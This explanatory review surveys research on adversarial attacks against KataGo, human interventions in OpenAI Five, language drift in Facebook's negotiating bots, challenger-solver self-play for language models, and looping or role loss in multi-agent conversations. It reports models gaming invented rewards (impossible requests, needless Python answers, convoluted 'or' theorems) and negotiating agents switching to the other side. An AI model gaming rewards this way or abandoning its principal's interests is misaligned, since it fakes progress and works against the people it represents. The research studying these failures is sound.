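KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-written positions that contained the ring. Later versions defended well against the original attacker, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked newer versions and tried two more defences. The table gives the main results from both papers.

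| Program under attack | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
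| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| New program with a different network design | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. Training on rings had made one known weakness harder to exploit but left KataGo open to this one, which does not involve rings.

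In the nine-round defence, the researchers deliberately set up an arms race between KataGo and an attacker. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its win rate levelled off, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo until it won most games or used up its computing budget. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were ordinary self-play.

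With a modest amount of search, each defender generally beat all the earlier attackers, and the attackers did well against all the earlier defenders, so the training did not cycle. Even when it searched heavily, though, the final defender lost 42% of its games to the final attacker. At the lower setting of 512 positions, it lost 81% to a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. An arms race can therefore produce lasting gains against past opponents while leaving a system vulnerable to strategies it has not faced.

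One reason may be that the attackers resembled each other. Each continued from the one before, and all of them used some version of the ring. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo did not generalise smoothly from one to the next. Judging the arms race by a single round could also be misleading. Three of the defenders looked unusually strong, but the final attacker beat them as well. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these defenders had scored well because the earlier attackers got stuck during training and were weak opponents.

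These defences still helped. A successful attack took more computing, and the new attacker won almost no games when the defender searched 4,096 positions. Stopping any one fixed attack also took little computing, but finding new attacks took much more. Over the nine rounds, the attackers used 18 times as much computing as the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that produce more varied attacks with less computing.

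They also trained a program with a different type of neural network, to test whether the standard design caused the weakness. The new program lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker. They regard self-play as a likely remaining cause, because a single opponent with the same strength and the same way of choosing moves may discourage exploration. They reached this conclusion by elimination, and a more general limitation of neural networks is also possible. Both papers recommend trying populations of opponents, but neither tests one at KataGo's level, so it is unclear whether a league like AlphaStar's would have found the ring.

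### What people supplied, and when they intervened

OpenAI Five chose its own moves, but people gave it a lot of help. They limited it to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and wrote scripts that bought its equipment. They rewarded it for kills and for collecting resources as well as for winning, and set the size of each reward mostly from their own knowledge of the game. In a small test where the reward depended only on winning or losing, the program learned much more slowly but still came to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently. AlphaStar also had human help, since its training used statistics from recorded human games.

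OpenAI's staff also changed the program more than twenty times during the ten months, not counting attempts they reversed. They usually made these changes, which they called "surgery", to add a capability or keep up with a new edition of Dota 2, not to get the program out of a loop. Afterwards they trained a second program, Rerun, with the final settings from the start. It used about a fifth of the computing power and won over 98% of games against OpenAI Five. The repeated changes had apparently left OpenAI Five weaker than it could have been, although Rerun benefited from what the staff had learned while making them.

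Some interventions did deal with learners that had got stuck. At one stage, all five heroes moved together along one of the map's three main paths and fought whoever came along. This worked in the short run but gave up the resources elsewhere on the map. The staff began assigning heroes to paths and penalising them for leaving. A later experiment on early training showed little benefit from the assignments, so the program might have abandoned the habit without them.

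Rerun had a more serious problem. As the agents began to use an item called Divine Rapier, their ratings against the reference programs fell, in what Berner and colleagues describe as a negative feedback loop. When they repeated the experiment without the item, the ratings kept rising. They suspect the problem arose because the item drops when its owner dies and an enemy can pick it up, which may have made the rewards too variable to learn from. An automatic rule could have stopped the run when the ratings fell, but people were needed to identify the item, and they could do that after the run had stopped.

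Human intervention could also be unhelpful. Shortly before a tournament in August 2018, the staff repeatedly changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, hoping for a sudden improvement. OpenAI Five lost both games. Berner and colleagues concluded that people relying on intuition under time pressure choose such settings poorly, and that automated systems should choose them in future.

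Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their attacking programs did. Watching the self-play games would probably not have helped, because both sides had the same blind spot. Once the attacking program had found the ring, a Go expert among the researchers learned the method from its game records. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without a computer's help. KataGo's developer could then write training positions by hand, and he added more as online players found new forms of the attack.

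## Experiments that train language models against each other

The rules of Go determine who has won, but developers who train language models against each other usually have to invent the scoring themselves. A model can often raise its score without getting better at the intended task. An early example is a 2017 experiment that newspapers later turned into a story about runaway machines.

### Facebook's negotiating bots

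In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks at Facebook to bargain in English. Two agents had to split a set of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points for the whole set, and the researchers chose the values so that the two agents could not both score 10. Each agent's reward was the value of its share, but both got zero if they recorded different deals at the end.

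The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. This made them fluent but too willing to compromise, so the researchers had an agent practise against a partner and adjusted it according to its scores. If a conversation was T words long and the agent scored r, the credit for its word at position t was based on

γ^(T−t) (r − μ),

where μ was the average score so far and γ was 0.95, which gave later words more weight. A score above the average made the agent's words in that conversation more likely in future, and a score below it made them less likely. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the words were good English.

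When the researchers updated both agents in this way, the agents' language moved away from human language. The researchers prevented this by freezing one agent. The frozen agent had learned its English from people and could not adapt to a new code, so the other agent had to keep using words its partner could interpret. After every four updates based on scores, the researchers made one based on the human conversations.

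The drawback of freezing the partner was that the learner became specialised against it. The trained agent beat the frozen one 7.1 points to 4.2, but lost to people 4.3 to 5.0. The strongest version, which also simulated possible continuations before choosing each message, narrowly outscored people but reached a deal with them in only 57% of negotiations, compared with 94% against the frozen agent. Lewis and colleagues found that their score-driven agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked on the frozen partner, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

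In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down bots that had invented their own language. WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) quotes a bot called Alice as writing "Balls have zero to me to me to me", with "to me" repeated several more times. The dialogue was genuine, but fear was not why the researchers intervened. According to Fortune (2026), they adjusted the settings because a private language was no use for negotiating with people, and then continued their work.

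The researchers gave the same explanation at the time. "Our interest was having bots who could talk to people," Lewis said, quoted in The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A "Creepy AI" For Inventing Its Own Language?*. The article says Facebook ended the project because the bots were disappointing. Dhruv Batra, another researcher, told a reporter that the team had not rewarded the bots for speaking normally, according to WTOP.

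The repeated words may have conveyed a number. Fortune explains that "i can i i everything else" meant something like "I'll have three, and you have everything else". If so, the bots were still bargaining rather than stuck in a conversational loop. Their scores could have been rising while their English got worse, and someone who tracked only the scores would have missed the problem.

### Why words lose their meaning

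Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, describe language drift as the gradual loss of grammar and meaning when agents train only to complete a task.

A simple argument shows why the task cannot prevent it. Suppose a speaker s chooses a word for each object and a listener l chooses an object for each word. They get a reward R(s, l) when the listener picks the right object. Now let σ be any reshuffling of the words. If the speaker applies σ and the listener reverses it, the listener picks the same objects as before, so

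R(σ∘s, l∘σ⁻¹) = R(s, l).

Ten words allow 10! = 3,628,800 codes that all earn the same reward, and ordinary English is only one of them. When both agents learn, small random changes can move them from one code to another, and the reward does not correct the drift. If the listener is frozen, a speaker that reshuffles its words will lose reward.

A common remedy adds a penalty for departing from the original language model. If π₀(w) is the probability that the original model gave to a message w, and π(w) is the probability now, the penalty is proportional to

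KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(w) log[π(w)/π₀(w)].

The penalty is zero when the two models are identical, and grows as the new model writes more messages that the original would rarely have written. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) gives an example from agents that describe pictures. Without the penalty, an agent's description degenerated into "it is camping camping". With the penalty, it produced "mike is sitting on the tent", which is good English but uses the wrong preposition for the picture.

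The penalty therefore protects grammar better than meaning. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) reports the same pattern in a translation game, where agents were rewarded only for the final translation, so their intermediate language could drift. Rewarding fluent sentences reduced the drift but did not preserve the sentences' meaning. Agents that were also trained to connect their sentences with images best preserved both fluency and meaning, and produced the best translations.

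Lu and colleagues copy an agent, train the copy on the task for a while, have the original learn by imitating the copy's messages, and then repeat the process with a new copy. This reduced drift and improved task performance in both a toy game and a translation game. The method doesn't need images, a separate grammar check, or a person to correct the language during training.

### One model sets tasks and another attempts them

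In much recent work, a *challenger* model writes tasks and a *solver* model attempts them. Developers hope this will keep supplying useful exercises when human-written ones run short.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, play both roles. For each request q, the solver wrote several answers, and a separate *reward model*, a network that estimates how good an answer is, gave each answer a a score R(q, a). If V(q) is the average score for that request and V is the average over all requests in the batch, the two roles receive

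solver: R(q, a) − V(q)
challenger: V − V(q).

The solver learns to improve on its other answers to the same request, while the challenger learns to write requests that get unusually bad answers. The challenger can easily get bad answers by requesting something impossible. One published request, written after 1,000 rounds, was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver's answer described this as highly challenging, if not impossible, but still included a design. It gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, but the true figure is about 11 times.

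In some runs, the play eventually became what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the solver commonly learned to answer most requests in the programming language Python, whether or not this helped. The researchers responded by adding a second score, for which the original model rated each exchange from 0 to 7, with points for a clear request and a useful answer. Both roles received this score, so both gained from a sensible exchange and the game was no longer zero-sum.

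They write that training could now continue more or less indefinitely, but the measured benefit was small. GPT-4o judged each trained model's answers against the original model's. Models trained by self-play won 40.1% of comparisons without the quality score and 40.6% with it, while conventional training on Alpaca, an existing set of requests, produced a win rate of 40.9%. The baseline is a third rather than a half because the researchers count ties separately. The quality score made more difference when self-play followed conventional training. The win rate then rose from 40.9% to 43.1% with the score and fell to 40.0% without it.

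The quality score may not be the only thing that prevented nonsense. The Python answers appeared with an earlier reward model. The researchers replaced it after finding that higher scores from it did not lead to better benchmark results under any training method. All the reported win rates come from runs with the replacement.

### R-Zero and its self-made answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, reward the challenger for tasks of middling difficulty instead of for the solver's failures. They start with two copies of a model and repeat these steps:

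1. The challenger writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct.
2. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. It earns 1 before the penalty if half the answers match, 0.2 if nine match, and nothing if all ten match.
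3. The improved challenger writes 8,000 new questions. The system keeps those for which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers match the most common one.
4. The solver trains on these questions and earns 1 for every answer that matches the most common one, and 0 for any other.

The preference for medium difficulty follows from how the solver learns. Its training compares different answers to the same question, so the solver learns nothing from a question if all its answers earn the same reward. The variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½.

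The system never checks whether the most common answer is true. Suppose six of the ten answers contain the same mistake and the other four are correct. The question passes the filter, the mistake becomes the official answer, and training makes the correct answer less likely. The solver may then make the same mistake in all ten answers, and the system will count the question as mastered.

The table gives average mathematics test scores for Qwen3 models of four sizes, measured in billions of parameters. The figures for the largest model come from the project page for *R-Zero*, which stops at the third round.

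| Model size | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16.77 | 27.39 | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7 | 32.71 | 39.19 | 39.20 | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4 | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 | 46.52 |
| 8 | 49.18 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 | – |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 5.5 points in that round and only one more over the next two, then lost 2.6 in the fourth. It still finished about four points above its starting score, and a developer who kept the best version would have gained more. Larger models began to decline later, but Huang and colleagues conclude that size only delays the decline and doesn't prevent it.

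One reason for the decline may be that the self-made answers become less reliable. As the challenger gets better at finding questions on which the solver's answers disagree, the most common answer becomes less trustworthy. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested R-Zero's questions on the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, using answers from the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reference. The untrained model got a larger share of the questions wrong when they came from later in R-Zero's training.

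R-Zero also provides some evidence that a solver improves more when its opponent also learns. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 44.36 after training on questions from an untrained challenger, compared with 48.06 after one round with a trained challenger. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 51.87 and 53.39.

### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the solver's vote with an independent check. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has one model write and solve coding tasks, and the system runs the code to find the correct result. If the solver succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the task's reward is 1 − p, or zero if p is zero. A task that the solver completes once in ten attempts gets 0.9, whereas R-Zero would give 0.2 to a question with 10% agreement. Favouring hard tasks is less risky here because a single success shows that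 the task is possible.

*SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models through self-play on multi-turn zero-sum games and presents this as a way to improve their reasoning. The rules of each game determine the winner, so a model cannot raise its score simply by agreeing with itself. However, some game-playing programs that also had reliable scores still fell into cycles during training or kept serious weaknesses.

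In the short runs that researchers have compared, a reliable check did not guarantee better results. Absolute Zero scored below R-Zero on average for both the 4-billion and 8-billion Qwen3 models (see the table below). This comparison does not isolate the effect of the checks, because Absolute Zero trained on programming and R-Zero on mathematics, which makes up five of the nine tests. Huang and colleagues also report that, with a small Llama-based model, Absolute Zero scored higher than R-Zero on general reasoning, at 16.0 against 11.1.

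### Adding human examples or documents

Yu and colleagues modified R-Zero to use some human-written material. Their system, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The challenger receives zero to five of these examples before writing each question, and the solver trains on a mix of human-written and machine-written questions.

In *SPICE* (2025), the challenger instead writes questions based on passages from a large document collection, and the system takes the correct answers from those passages. This makes the challenger less likely to invent facts and gives it information that the solver lacks. In R-Zero, both roles start with the same knowledge.

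Yu and colleagues compared the methods on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Training | Outside material or check | 4-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Results of running code | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
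| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | All 232,000 human examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Zero, which uses self-play without outside material, raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average by 3.8 points, and R-Few with 5% of the examples raised it by 6.8. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the gains were 6.3 and 8.8 points. SPICE did better than R-Few on the smaller model and worse on the larger one. Outside material therefore helped, but R-Zero achieved more than half of R-Few's gain on both models without it.

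The human examples may account for only part of the difference between R-Few and R-Zero, because R-Few also has a warm-up stage and a new way of selecting questions by difficulty. Removing either one lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 71.0 to 69.1. No published test of R-Few removes only the human examples. The scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE come from an earlier report by SPICE's developers, while Yu and colleagues ran R-Zero themselves.

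The questions themselves give clearer evidence that the human examples kept training on course. Yu and colleagues measured the variety of R-Zero's questions by counting distinct pairs of neighbouring words. This measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then rose again. The rise was misleading because the questions had become extremely long, and longer texts contain more distinct pairs. With human examples, variety and length stayed steady. Even for R-Few, however, Yu and colleagues claim only that the examples delay the plateau.

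Another failure resembles the cycles in game-playing systems. According to *R-Diverse* (2026), these methods discourage repetition only within the current batch, so the challenger can return to kinds of question it used in earlier rounds. Its questions may also look different but require the same reasoning.

### Longer runs

Most of these experiments were short. R-Few's solver, for example, trained for 100 steps. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for about 200 rounds and found that it could collapse even when a program checked every answer.

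Their solver wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. The aim was to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323. For each unsolved theorem, the challenger wrote a related but easier one for practice. The challenger received no reward for the easiest 30% of the practice theorems or for those the solver never proved. For each of the others, it received a reward of 1 − s, where s was the share of the solver's attempts that succeeded.

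When this was the challenger's only reward, it learned to write convoluted theorems. Late in the run, over 80% of them had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", which made them long and awkward but not useful as practice for the real targets. Lean could not detect this problem because it checks only whether a proof is valid.

To fix this, the researchers added a third copy of the model, called the Guide, which scored each practice theorem for its relevance to the target and for how simply it was stated. The system multiplied this score by the difficulty reward, so a theorem had to do well on both. The Guide kept the share of "or" conclusions close to the level in the original set. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the full method would eventually solve 7% more of the theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their estimates of the eventual solve rate varied by about 1.1% when they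 left out some of the data.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover solved with four attempts per theorem. The smaller model had an advantage, because it had trained on these theorems throughout and produced 6.3 million proofs and practice theorems. Still, the result shows that self-play can keep making progress for much longer than it did in R-Zero.

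Freezing the challenger so that it could not learn was not a good alternative, because the solver quickly ran out of practice theorems it could learn from. The long-run gains therefore depended on a challenger that kept learning, even though that challenger was also the part that went wrong.

### A person, human data or a reliable check?

Freezing a partner, penalising drift, adding examples and scoring questions all worked automatically, without anyone following the training and intervening between rounds. An automatic monitor might also detect when to stop. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) describes the usual course of self-training as early improvement, then a plateau, then decline, and proposes predicting the decline by tracking how much a model can still learn from its own output. Regularly testing a system like R-Zero on questions with known answers and keeping the best version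 would already prevent most of the decline.

Preventing a model from getting worse is easier than making it keep improving. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that a model keeps improving only if the amount of information it can learn increases from round to round. Code execution, documents and human examples add information from outside a model that writes its own questions, answers and feedback.

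That outside material has to be relevant to the task. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two older models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on their own output for ten generations, without an opponent. They measured compositionality, the property that lets a reader work out a phrase's meaning from its parts. When the models were trained on all of their output, compositionality rose and then fell. Selecting output at random did not prevent the fall, but selecting it according to a task did.

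The best-supported remedy is therefore a reliable check of both the questions and the answers. Lean verified the proofs perfectly, but the practice theorems still became useless. The Guide fixed this without human-written practice theorems, although the targets came mostly from a collection of school and university problems. Human examples and documents seem to work similarly, by showing the challenger what a sensible question looks like.

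People were still important in working out what to check. Bailey and colleagues read the theorems generated in a long trial run, identified their flaws and wrote instructions telling the Guide to mark down theorems with those flaws. They also gave a reward of zero to every proof containing the Lean command "try", which often sent the solver into infinite loops. Kuba and colleagues had to notice that answers in Python were no help.

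## Experiments that leave language models to talk or work together

Two language models can get stuck even if nobody is training them. Their weights stay fixed while they talk, but each message changes the text they respond to and makes some replies more likely than others.

### Why an exchange starts to repeat

A language model writes by choosing a likely next word given the text so far, called its *context*, then adding that word to the context and choosing again. A phrase that has just appeared is more likely to appear again, since names, refrains and list formats recur in ordinary writing. A person talking to a model usually disrupts such patterns by asking new questions, correcting mistakes or getting bored. When two models talk to each other, everything new in the context comes from them, so any habit they share can build up.

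A tendency too slight to notice in one reply can dominate a long exchange. As a hypothetical example, suppose each reply is 5% warmer in tone than the message before it, measured from a neutral level. After 60 replies, the warmth has grown by a factor of 1.05⁶⁰ ≈ 18.7, although real tone can't grow without limit. If a person instead writes every second message and returns only half the warmth, each pair of messages multiplies the warmth by 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.525, and it soon fades. Ko and Geiping (2026) mention compounding of this kind in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* as a possible explanation for conversations that end in mutual praise, but they note that the phenomenon remains poorly understood.

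Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, connected two older models, Mistral Nemo and Llama 2. Both were *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have not had the further training that makes a chatbot. Neither model had any instructions, and each saw only the other's latest output. The researchers ran 50 conversations of 25 turns each, with one message from each model per turn. The opening sentences came from novels, news articles, Wikipedia, scientific papers and a chatbot.

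In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models fell into repetition. One conversation began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended as a list of sentences about liking to go to the local pharmacy, post office, library and so on. Each model's entire context was the message it had just received, so once a message repeated a single sentence pattern, the most likely continuation was more of the same. The two models ran as separate processes with different weights, so a loop does not require copies of one model or a shared memory.

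The set-up probably made repetition more likely than it would be in practice. Each output stopped at 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), often mid-sentence, and Maiti and colleagues acknowledge that longer outputs might change the pattern. Developers also rarely build agents from base models with no instructions. Some of the 15 conversations that avoided repetition were no better, because they jumped to computer code or lists of numbers.

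### Gratitude and symbols

Chatbots can converge on a mood or a subject as well as a phrase. In 2025, Anthropic reported that two copies of its model Claude Opus 4, left to talk to each other, tended to drift into what it called a "spiritual bliss" attractor. According to Ko and Geiping, this happened in more than 90% of the conversations. The copies began by discussing philosophy, then thanked each other, and ended up exchanging symbols and using very few different words.

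In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) looked for the same pattern in seven other models. In each dialogue, two copies of one model exchanged 60 messages, starting with "Hello!". Their prompt set no task and left them free to explore. A separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the seven models, then sorted the dialogues into six phases. The last two, spiritual convergence and compression into symbols, counted as bliss.

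Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. The pattern is therefore not limited to Anthropic's models, and not all of them show it. The judge was also a participant, which is a weakness, but a separate numerical comparison of the messages also grouped the bliss dialogues apart from the others. The researchers did not run these dialogues with the two most capable models in their study, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

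Lopez-Sola and colleagues also placed finished dialogues in the models' contexts and then sent the models harmful requests. Every model that was not already nearly perfect gave safe answers more often than without a dialogue, though GPT-4.1 nano improved only marginally. The gains were larger after blissful dialogues, but those came mostly from different models, and a dialogue about arithmetic also made DeepSeek safer. However, Grok refused about six times as many harmless requests as it did without a dialogue.

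The copies had no task to fail at. Someone who wanted a philosophical discussion would probably consider the last messages a waste, but these experiments measured where conversations settle, not whether a group of agents can get work done.

### Twenty turns on twenty topics

Ko and Geiping had two agents debate one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They told one agent to support a statement and the other to oppose it, and gave each agent reasons for its side. Some debates were between copies of one model, and others used 17 pairings of different models. Claude Opus 4.5 debated only itself, for ten turns, because of its cost.

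To compare the debates, the researchers turned each response into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar responses lay close together. They subtracted the average for each topic to show differences between models rather than topics. The same-model debates started close together and gradually moved apart. Whatever the topic, each model's final responses gathered in a region the researchers call a *basin*.

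They measured how separate the basins were with a score. Let W(A) be the average squared distance of model A's final responses from their centre, and let d²(A, B) be the average squared distance between a final response from A and one from B. The score is

S(A) = min over B of d²(A, B) / W(A),

so it compares the nearest other model with A's own spread. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat every score above 1 as a sign of separation.

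That threshold is too low. If μ_A and μ_B are the two centres, expanding the average gives

d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖².

The first term alone makes the score at least 1, and two models with identical final responses would score 2. Four of the eight models scored below 2, so the score cannot establish that their basins are separate. A score below 2 doesn't prove overlap either, because a model scores lower if its nearest neighbour's responses are more tightly grouped than its own.

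Other results are better evidence that the basins are real. When the researchers repeated some debates with three different random seeds, the final responses returned to similar regions. They also ran a control in which both copies were called "discussants" and had no side to defend. The conversations again started close together and separated by model. The models therefore settled into their habits even without an instruction to disagree, which could otherwise explain why two agents repeat themselves.

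In the mixed debates, partners usually became more alike without becoming the same. The researchers compared the distance between two models' final responses after a mixed debate with the distance after each had debated itself:

C = 1 − (distance after the mixed debate) / (distance after separate same-model debates).

The gap shrank by 23.6% on average, so a gap of 10 units would shrink to 7.64. It shrank by 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, but grew by 1.3% for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

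Models also differed in how much they influenced each other. On a scale where 0 is a model's usual endpoint and 1 is its partner's, GPT-4.1 nano moved to 0.665 on average and Claude Haiku to 0.266. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, as in "The conversation was real and constrained", and its partners did this more with Haiku than with copies of themselves. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 were the most likely to make their partners use flattery. A developer therefore can't predict how a pair will talk by testing each model separately, and replacing one partner may change the pattern without removing it.

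Models that settled into a style did not always reach agreement. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral positions in mixed debates, and GPT models told to oppose a statement sometimes came to support it. Grok kept its assigned position throughout. The researchers did not score the quality of the arguments, so the other models' shifts could be either thoughtful compromise or drift from the assigned task.

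### Agents that adopt their partner's role

An agent's style becomes a practical problem when it makes the agent work for the wrong side. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had one agent act for a customer and another for a seller of hotel rooms, cars or industrial supplies. Each agent had private instructions and tools, and either could end the conversation. In one exchange, the customer's agent started to talk like hotel staff and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. The researchers call this loss of role *echoing*.

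They ran more than 2,500 conversations with 66 combinations of models and settings. GPT-4o read each completed conversation and judged whether an agent had abandoned its role, agreeing with human readers in 91.1% of a sample of 150. Echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70% across models, and the customer's agent was usually the one that changed. The variation makes it hard to call echoing a general property of language models:

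- Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations, depending on the type of sale.
- GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations.
- GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10% in all three types.

Models that reasoned before answering echoed, or lost their role, in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models that did not, and more reasoning made almost no further difference. Telling the customer's agent to represent only the customer helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly improved. Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, so a test lasting three or four turns would miss most of it. It was much less common in consultations between a doctor and a patient, who had no conflicting financial interests.

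Shekkizhar and colleagues reduced echoing most by requiring agents to fill in two fields for every reply, one describing their role and one containing the message. Echoing fell from 32.8% to 9%, but these figures are not directly comparable because the second leaves out the model that echoed most. It covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, since the Gemini models could not use the format with their tools.

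Echoing didn't usually prevent a deal. About 93% of all runs ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers analysed only those. Their rates therefore show how often agents lost their role in conversations that ordinary monitoring would count as successes. A completed booking is a poor measure of progress for a customer who wanted a good price.

They argue that a human partner would normally notice and correct an agent that had switched sides. This is plausible, since a hotel receptionist would find it strange for a guest to start selling rooms. But they did not run the same negotiations with people, so the experiment does not show how much a person would help. The two-field reply shows that some of the correction can be automated.

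### Finding a solution and losing it again

Maiti and colleagues measured repetition, and the Claude experiments and the debates measured style. Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, gave agents a task and checked the result. The task was to "Write a mathematical game of Fibonacci" in C. A "programmer" wrote the code while a "designer" model suggested improvements, and the researchers ran the resulting programs to see if they were right.

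They tested 12 pairs drawn from seven openly available models and allowed up to 10,000 iterations. Four pairs started with a correct solution, but only one kept it. The other eight never produced one. The table shows six of the pairs, with the number of iterations in which they repeated themselves and the size of DeepSeek-R1 in billions of parameters.

| Designer and programmer | Correct solution | Repeated iterations |
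|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (70) with itself | Kept throughout | 7,655 |
| Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 (7) | Lost after 3 iterations | 9,678 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7) and Llama 3.3 | Lost after 21 | None reported |
| Llama 3.3 with itself | Lost after 69 | None reported |
| Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 (7) | Never found | 9,730 |
| Qwen 3 with itself | Never found | 92 |

If the researchers had stopped every conversation after the first iteration, four of the 12 pairs would have ended with a working program instead of one. No pair recovered a correct solution after losing it, and none that started with a wrong solution found a correct one later.

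Repetition was a poor predictor of success. The pair that kept its solution repeated itself for thousands of iterations, while two of the pairs that lost theirs had no reported repetition. Basu and colleagues suggest that repetition can sometimes be gradual refinement. A simpler explanation is that the successful pair had finished but had no way to act on that. Most of its later messages were instructions for compiling and running the program. By the cost-and-progress test from the first section, those iterations were unproductive, even though the pair did best.

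Whether the code compiled was no better a measure of success. When Qwen 3 worked with itself, its code always compiled but never solved the task, whereas only 3.29% of the successful pair's turns compiled, largely because most contained no code. New ideas could also be harmful. When a solution was lost, it was usually because the designer had brought up related topics, so new ideas help only if someone or something keeps them relevant to the task.

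The experiment by Basu and colleagues is a severe but narrow test of unattended work. It used a single vague task and ran each pair only twice. The successful pair was also the largest, so its success may reflect model size rather than a better way of cooperating. The agents had minimal instructions and were not asked to stop when they were done. Such exchanges can also last a long time in less controlled settings. *Agents of Chaos* describes a nine-day conversation between agents.

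### Failures in agent teams

More realistic systems give agents a plan, tools and a way to finish. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven such systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* and listed 14 kinds of failure in a taxonomy called MAST. An earlier version of the paper covered just over 200 tasks. The October 2025 version covers 1,642 *traces*, complete records of what the agents wrote and did.

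The researchers developed the list by closely reading 150 traces. Human annotators agreed well when they applied it, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then checked a language model's labels against human ones before using the model to label the larger collection.

The systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. These rates do not rank the systems, because the researchers did not test them all on the same tasks. They also predate the current generation of models. The types of failure are more informative:

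- Repeating a step that an agent had already completed made up 15.7% of the recorded failures.
- Not recognising when to stop made up 12.4%.
- Stopping too early made up 6.2%.

Repeating steps and not knowing when to stop together account for 28.1% of the recorded failures. Loops are therefore a substantial problem, but most failures were of other kinds, such as ignoring part of the task or failing to check the result. A supervisor or program that only ended loops would not prevent these other failures, and it could make systems stop too early more often.

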